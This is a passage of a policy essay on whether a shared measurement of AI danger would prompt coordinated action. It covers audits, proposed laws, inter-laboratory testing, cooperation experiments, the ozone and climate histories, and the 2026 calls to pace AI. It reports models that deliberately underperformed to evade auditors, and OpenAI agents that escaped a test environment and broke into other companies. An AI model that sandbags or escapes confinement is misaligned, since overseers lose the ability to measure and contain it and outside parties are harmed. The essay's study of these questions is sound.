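| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
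| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Federal bill | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Federal bill | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

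SB 53 partly covers unreleased models. Large developers must send California's emergency agency summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, though they may answer that they involved none.

An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, stored the results and followed its own rules, even if those tests measure the wrong thing. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, the auditors will also have a reason to keep their clients happy.

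Each of the federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act would do the most about access, because it would let government evaluators enter a company uninvited. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and it has one Republican backer. For now, American companies have made a looser promise. Anthropic says signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

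A law of this kind could persuade Americans who distrust the companies. It would do less to persuade the Chinese government, because the findings would come from American officials examining American firms.

### International assessment

Two international efforts review the evidence on AI but don't run their own tests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which first appeared in full in January 2025. About 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated advisers for that edition. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to write annual summaries that inform policy without prescribing it. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States voted against.

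Such bodies can do for AI what the UN's radiation committee did for fallout in 1958, when scientists from rival powers agreed on the state of the evidence. But that committee could draw on measurements from laboratories in many countries, while a panel on AI has to work largely from what a few companies publish or allow others to publish, and cannot recover material that has been redacted.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that Google, Meta and the two largest powers, the United States and China, did not sign. Two weeks after the signing,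 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

### How a comparison between laboratories would work

Chemists who distrust one another's results can send the same sample to several laboratories and see whether the answers match. An equivalent exercise for AI could go like this:

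1. The organisers choose a reference model that every laboratory can run on its own computers. Its parameters must stay fixed, so an openly published model is the natural choice. They add a frontier model whose developer agrees to freeze one version.
2. People who work for none of the laboratories write new tasks and keep them sealed. They publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character, so that everyone can later confirm that the tasks stayed the same.
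3. Each laboratory registers its plan: the software around the model, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scoring rules.
4. Separate teams run the tasks without seeing one another's results, and send complete records to the organisers by a deadline.
5. The organisers compare the results for the reference model first. A disagreement there comes from the laboratories, because the model is the same.
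6. They publish every result, including the outliers, and the teams try to trace the differences to particular choices.

Metrologists have a simple way to judge whether two results differ too much:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their 95% uncertainties. If E is above 1, the gap is larger than the stated uncertainties can easily account for. Suppose two laboratories each give the reference model one attempt at the same 100 tasks, and it completes 60 at one laboratory and 75 at the other. If the attempts are independent, the uncertainties are about 9.6 and 8.5 percentage points, and E is 15/12.8, or about 1.2, so the laboratories would need to explain the gap. If the model had completed 60 and 70, E would be about 0.8, and chance alone might explain the gap.

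The exercise would be worth running twice. In the first round, every team would use the same set-up, and the scores should agree if the procedure is reproducible. In the second, each team would try to get the best performance it could. These scores should differ, and the highest one that other teams can reproduce is the best evidence of capability. Averaging the second-round scores would hide that figure, which is the one a regulator wants to know.

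A laboratory can prepare a milk sample with a known amount of strontium-90, but nobody knows the true capability of any AI model. Testing a reference model can therefore show whether laboratories agree, but not whether they are right. Organisers could get closer to a known standard by training a model to hide an ability and seeing which laboratories find it. AISI and its partners tried something similar in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones.

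No one seems to have carried out all six steps for a frontier model, although institutes have tried parts of the design. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B as a pilot for the international network. In a second exercise, members of the network tested two models in ten languages, so most members did not repeat one another's measurements. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, including their ability to hack. Its organisers said they were mainly studying problems of method, and put less weight on the scores.

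In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results, including criticism. This is a promising sign that competitors will tolerate being tested by each other, but the two companies used different tests, so the exercise could not show whether both would get the same number.

Software is less of an obstacle than it was. AISI gives away Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and METR's testing platform is also open source, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Closed frontier models are a harder problem, because the developer receives the sealed tasks as soon as the first laboratory uses them. All the teams would have to run the tasks at about the same time, or in a secure facility that the developer cannot monitor. They would also need a common procedure. Elmore said in December that AISI would publish details of new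 international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

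## Does a trusted reading lead societies to act?

Even if laboratories in the United States and China tested the same AI model and accepted each other's results, their governments might do nothing, because agreeing on a measurement doesn't commit anyone to act on it. Some governments restricted CFCs before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. Carbon dioxide has kept building up despite decades of very accurate measurement. Experiments suggest that people act together much more readily when they know what level is dangerous, and nobody knows that level for AI.

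### How a shared number could help

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This matters when people will act only if they expect others to act too. For example, the heads of two AI companies might both think their models are becoming dangerous and want to slow down together, but each might carry on for fear that the other will.

Suppose one of them rates the outcomes as 4 if both companies slow down, 3 if their own company keeps racing, and 0 if it slows down alone. If q is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4q on average, so it is the better choice only if:

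4q > 3

The rival must therefore be more than 75% likely to slow down. A published reading could raise this probability, q, above 75% if both companies had agreed beforehand what to do when the reading reached a certain value. Giving each company the same reading in private might not, since neither would know that the other had seen it.

A trusted reading alone cannot help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the example, suppose racing while the rival slows down were worth 5. Racing would then yield 5 rather than 4 if the rival slowed down, and 3 rather than 0 if it raced, so each side would race even if it trusted the other to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the competition between AI companies this way. If the description is right, a slowdown also requires someone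 to change the payoffs, for instance by penalising whoever races.

The asteroid warning network has an agreed threshold for notifying the United Nations, which is a 1% probability of impact. Its members therefore did not have to argue in January 2025 about whether the asteroid 2024 YR4 was worrying enough to report.

### Does AI need a fire alarm?

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete questionnaires in a room that gradually filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

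In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) builds an argument about AI on this experiment. He suggests that people hide their worry to avoid looking foolish, then take one another's calm as a sign that all is well. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others hear it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

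Yudkowsky argued that no such signal would ever come for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. There would be signs of its approach, but people could always dispute them. One reason is that nobody knows in advance how hard a task is for a machine. The first impressive tasks that AI masters therefore tend to be ones whose difficulty people had overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned that AI had improved, but also that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Whenever a model passes a new benchmark, a sceptic can likewise reply that the task was easier than people had assumed.

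Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised the first one. At a conference where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked the panel for the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future was not based on a worked-out model of progress.

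Katja Grace (2021), who has surveyed thousands of AI researchers, replied that even real fire alarms do not work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks societies usually respond to danger without an alarm, as evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking first. In her view, fear of looking foolish slows this process but does not stop it.

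Grace does think an alarm can help cautious people by giving them a reason to act that does not depend on their own judgement, much as a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen, helps a hypochondriac to be believed. By the same reasoning, a trusted reading of AI danger could be valuable even if it convinced no sceptics, because it would protect worried people who wanted to speak up.

Her examples of ignored alarms are anecdotes, so they show that alarms can fail but not how often. Events in 2026 support her main point, since by July, after years of accumulating evidence and argument, the chief scientists of leading companies were publicly asking for ways to slow AI down. Yudkowsky had accepted that blatant signs might make such talk respectable shortly before the end, but he expected disagreement to continue, and it has. In September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy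 humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026).

### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

Economists have tested whether knowing the danger level helps people to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at a German university into groups of ten and gave them a game with these rules:

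1. Each student has €11 to spend on chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each.
2. Every chip that anyone contributes pays €0.05 to each member of the group.
3. Unless the group contributes at least 150 chips, every member loses €15.
4. Before contributing, students propose a target for the group and pledge an amount of their own, but neither is binding.

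A fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If the other nine students contribute their share, a student who gives nothing saves €6 but loses €15, so it pays to contribute.

In another version, a spinning wheel set the threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 chips after the students had contributed. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the chance of the loss by one percentage point. A chip cost €1 but was worth only €0.20 to the student who bought it, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and the usual €0.05. It was worth €2 to the group of ten, so each student would have liked somebody else to buy it, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma.

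When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Half of the 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, but this did not worsen their results. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that the loss was inevitable. The other four reduced its probability to between 80% and 93% but still suffered it. Students who knew only the range of the threshold proposed contributing more than the others did, an average of 166 chips per group, but they pledged about 158 and contributed 77.

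Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, an expensive chip is worth buying for oneself when:

15 / w + 0.05 ≥ 1

This holds if w is at most about 15.8, so the theory predicts cooperation when the range is 10 chips wide and failure when it is 20.

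| Possible threshold (chips) | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results in the first and last rows are identical to the 2012 results and probably come from the same groups, so they do not count as a replication. The middle rows are new and fit the prediction well. Trust declined along with cooperation. Students largely kept their promises when doing so was also in their own interest.

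A real warning would arrive after years of uncertainty, when people had fallen into the habit of doing too little. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) recreated this situation in a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. At first, the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $108 and $132, and others that it was between $84 and $156.

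The narrower warning raised contributions in the second half of the game, and the wider one made no significant difference. Seven of the ten groups with the narrower warning contributed at least $120, the middle of the range, compared with three of the ten with no warning. With so few groups, that difference could be chance. Only two groups with the narrower warning contributed the $132 needed to be safe.

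### What a danger with no known threshold needs

More precise capability tests would not by themselves solve the problem the students faced. Even if METR established that a model's time horizon was 27 hours, give or take one hour, nobody would know whether people lose control of AI at 30 hours, at 3,000 or at no particular horizon. Experts have not agreed on even a wide range for where the danger lies on that scale.

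AI is also harder than the game because the students knew that every value in the range was equally likely. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that studies disagree about whether people cooperate even less when they do not know the probabilities.

Barrett and Dannenberg's formula also gives a reason for hope, because cooperation can survive a wider range of uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. If each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the limit on the width of that range would rise from about 16 chips to 158, and each would still have a reason to contribute even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. People who believe that AI could kill everyone should therefore be willing to cooperate despite great uncertainty about when. Surveys of expert opinion include many such people, but also many who think such a loss very unlikely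 and so don't have this reason to cooperate.

A known threshold for catastrophe makes cooperation easier because the harm from crossing it deters countries from doing so. As Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". Limits that people choose for convenience don't have this deterrent. For example, Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the speed of AI progress as a threshold, but nothing in particular happens to a company when it crosses that threshold. Governments that chose such a limit would have to punish violations themselves.

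The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. Once enough countries had joined, the others lost more by staying out than they saved by continuing to use the chemicals. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties designed this way for dangers whose thresholds scientists cannot locate. A treaty on AI could restrict the sale of chips to countries that refuse to join, and its members would not have to agree on how dangerous any model was.

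Students playing for a few euros are an imperfect guide to how governments behave. The students were anonymous equals who could not punish one another, and in the German experiments they played for real only once. Governments negotiate for years, differ greatly in power, and can impose sanctions or send inspectors, all of which should make cooperation easier. But the students had advantages that governments lack. The experimenters guaranteed that the threshold existed, and no student could get ahead of the others by causing the loss. A country that races ahead in AI may gain military and commercial power over its rivals even if the race makes everyone less safe.

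Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate talks, where governments have set ambitious goals, pledged less than the goals require and may deliver less still. But they designed the game with those talks in mind, so the resemblance is not an independent test. The experiments are most useful as evidence about incentives, because they show why sincere agreement on a goal may not be enough. They cannot predict how likely two particular governments are to cooperate.

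### What measurement can do without a threshold

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the evaluator Transluce, argued in 2026 that measurement drives governance in three ways, none of which strictly requires a known danger level. It helps people decide what to work on, it changes the incentives of those who cause the harm, and it lets regulators enforce rules.

His clearest example is methane, a greenhouse gas. Oil and gas sites leaked it largely unnoticed until infrared imaging from satellites revealed the leaks and the companies responsible. Operators now often repair major leaks within days, and the European Union has set standards for imported fossil fuels that satellites can help verify. Fuel economy rules for cars similarly depended on the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that simulates a road so testers can repeat the same drive.

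For AI, Steinhardt thinks METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's compute figures already help people plan. He hopes that publicly ranking models on faults such as flattery and deception would make companies compete to reduce them, as they now compete on capability leaderboards. He also points out that laws requiring state-of-the-art evaluations are hard to enforce while developers largely decide how to test their own models.

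Steinhardt concedes that AI has no obvious counterpart to carbon dioxide. Scientists chose to track that gas because they understood how emissions lead to warming, but nobody has an equally clear account of how the measured capabilities lead to catastrophe. The methane example has the same limit, because a satellite image identifies a leak, its owner and the remedy, whereas a high time horizon doesn't point to a fault that an engineer could repair. The approach is more promising for flattery, which testers can provoke and count, than for loss of control.

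Measurement is only half of his argument. He thinks cheap wind and solar power has probably done the most to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, because it made clean energy the profitable choice. He therefore wants cheaper ways to evaluate models, and methods that let auditors check a company's work without seeing its secrets. Transluce builds such tools, so it would benefit if governments and companies took his advice, but that is no reason to reject the historical examples.

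### Is a reading necessary?

The early restrictions on CFCs show that governments can act without a trusted reading. In 1974, Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hair spray, when they had a theory and laboratory chemistry but no measured ozone loss. Consumers boycotted the products. By 1978, North American manufacturers had stopped using CFCs in all but essential aerosols, such as medical ones, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021).

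This was a large step, because such aerosols had made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, but it was also easy, because companies had other propellants. Most of the world did not follow, and growth in other uses of CFCs cancelled out the reduction. A few countries took this easy measure on the basis of theory alone, but binding limits for everyone came only after the Halley readings, even though negotiators did not formally rely on them.

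Willi and colleagues calculated what the delay cost. They imagined that from 1975 the whole world had replaced CFCs wherever it could, using methods they considered feasible at the time. They then compared the resulting amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere with what actually accumulated:

| | Effect of acting from 1975 |
|---|---|
| Peak level outside the polar regions | About 20% lower |
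| Return to the 1980 level outside the polar regions | About 20 years sooner |
| Peak level over the poles | About 30% lower |
| End of the Antarctic ozone hole | About 25 years sooner |
| Greenhouse gas emissions, 1975–2000 | Lower by the equivalent of 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide |

The last figure is about 16% of the carbon dioxide the world emitted over those years. But the ozone hole would still have formed, because factories had already made too much of the chemicals. At its peak, it would have resembled the hole of about 1985, when the British scientists reported it.

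The estimate probably overstates the benefit of early action somewhat. Willi and colleagues rely on some replacements that reached the market only in the late 1980s, once a treaty was expected, and they assume that poorer countries would have switched at the same time as rich ones. They do not blame the governments of the 1970s, which had no good estimate of the costs and expected noticeable ozone loss only in the middle of the twenty-first century. The calculation still shows the weakness of waiting for a reading of the damage, because when a cause takes decades to have its full effect, much of the harm is already unavoidable by the time the measurement is clear.

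Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, argues that AI does not need an agreed reading either. He says experts are divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. If engineers were this divided over whether a bridge would collapse, he says, the authorities would close it at once. The comparison is sound for anyone who accepts the lower range, but it does not address people who consider even 2% far too high, or who expect a rival to keep developing AI if they stop.

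### Is a reading enough?

Carbon dioxide is the best evidence that a trusted reading is not enough to make societies act. The chemist Charles Keeling began measuring it continuously at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, when the air contained about 315 parts per million. The concentration has since passed 420, and annual global emissions from fossil fuels have grown roughly fourfold.

The measurement of carbon dioxide in the air meets most of the criteria for a shared indicator. It has a stable unit, any country can repeat it, and measuring the air does not change it. Scientists also know how the gas warms the planet. Governments that accept all this still disagree about who should pay to reduce emissions, and each benefits from the fossil fuels its own country burns while the damage is shared by all.

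The carbon dioxide record probably helped. Emissions might have risen even faster without it, and a climate treaty is hard to imagine if nobody could tell whether the gas was accumulating. But the record could not remove the conflict of interest, and for decades coal, oil and natural gas had no cheap replacement.

CFCs were easier to cut than carbon dioxide. Relatively few factories made them, and Willi and colleagues note that replacing them cost so little that few consumers noticed. The cost of acting therefore explains more of the difference in outcome between ozone and climate than the quality of the measurements does. AI is more like carbon dioxide in this respect. About 40% of the value of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, and companies have no harmless substitute for a more capable model.

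### What people cited in 2026

Calls to slow AI multiplied in 2026, and their wording gives some evidence of what people found persuasive. On 4 June Anthropic asked for a way to coordinate a global pause. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. Its argument included a measurement, although the share of code a model writes is a poor guide to how much faster research is going.

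On 28 July employees of several leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text, which 1,224 people had signed by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the tools are for use if one ever becomes necessary.

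The signatories cited no measurement or incident. They argued that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They named no level at which the tools should come into use. OpenAI was equally vague in its endorsement, placing the need for pacing "at some point in the future". In the terms of Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the signatories want to prepare for a threshold whose location is unknown.

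Some signatories gave their own reasons. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed as Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters, and wanted the option of a slowdown until they can. Xerxes saw the lack of a reading as the reason to prepare. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI asked for more openness about training and the pace of progress, because voters and officials need that information to make decisions.

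The letter also created some common knowledge by showing employees, and everyone else, how many people at rival companies shared their concern. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was glad to see a consensus across the companies, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic about the future largely because of it. But by one count on the first evening, only about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

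Incidents had a more visible effect on some people. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. He later said society might need slower AI development while it adapted. Mowshowitz, who had thought it premature to force companies to slow down, wrote that the breach should change people's view and that OpenAI in particular might need to halt.

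State lawmakers also reacted to incidents. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI laws called the models' recent behaviour "a warning shot to us all" and urged the companies to coordinate on pacing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called for binding rules in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* begins by describing how models went, in four years, from hardly being able to program to writing most of the leading companies' software. In September he called for a slowdown. By then he knew about the July incidents and had Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research, so the timing alone cannot separate the influence of the incidents from that of the estimates.

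His November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), depends on measurement, whatever prompted it. One of its proposals is that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A regulator could enforce this only with an agreed way to decide when one model is much stronger than another, and a company eager to continue would have a strong incentive to dispute the result.

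### Trump and the midterm elections

Trump's statements on AI were mixed. Three weeks after the "hoax" remark, he announced a task force on AI led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

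The condition he set in early November concerned a rival country, not a level of danger. AI capabilities kept rising throughout this period, so a steady response to the measurements would not have reversed within weeks. A disclosure in April may have had more effect on his administration. Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this jolted the administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. The disclosure demonstrated a particular ability, which officials could understand without a scale or a trend line.

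*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how candidates of both parties campaigned in the November midterm elections on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Voters can see these harms for themselves. An electricity bill is a reading of sorts, but it has no connection with loss of control.

According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), AI does not seem to have decided many votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's did poorly, and the new Congress is much more likely to pass strong legislation. The election may therefore lead to rules on catastrophic risk even though the campaign was mostly about other things.

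### Has METR's chart moved anyone?

METR's chart of time horizons is AI's closest equivalent to Keeling's record, and it has most clearly influenced forecasters. A single new estimate led Cotra to abandon her prediction for 2026. Steinhardt uses the chart as his main example of a measurement that helps people plan. Both work on evaluating AI, so their interest is weak evidence about politicians or the public.

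The employees' letter does not mention the chart, and neither do the signatories whose comments Mowshowitz collected. This is weak evidence that the chart did not influence them, because people rarely list everything that shaped their views. Employees also see their companies' internal results before METR publishes anything, and their belief that automated research is close could rest partly on the trend the chart shows.

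The order of events suggests that incidents prompt action more than measurements do. The chart had been rising for 16 months when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, and Altman said the break-in had forced a pause in training. But the two causes are hard to separate, since less capable agents could not have broken in. People who had followed the chart may also have been more ready to see the break-in as a warning rather than a freak accident. Researchers could test this by asking officials and company leaders what had changed their minds before reminding them of the chart.

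Training compute is the AI measurement with the most definite effect on behaviour, because a developer whose model crosses the EU's threshold must notify the Commission. Legislators imposed that duty in advance, without knowing whether models above the threshold were dangerous.
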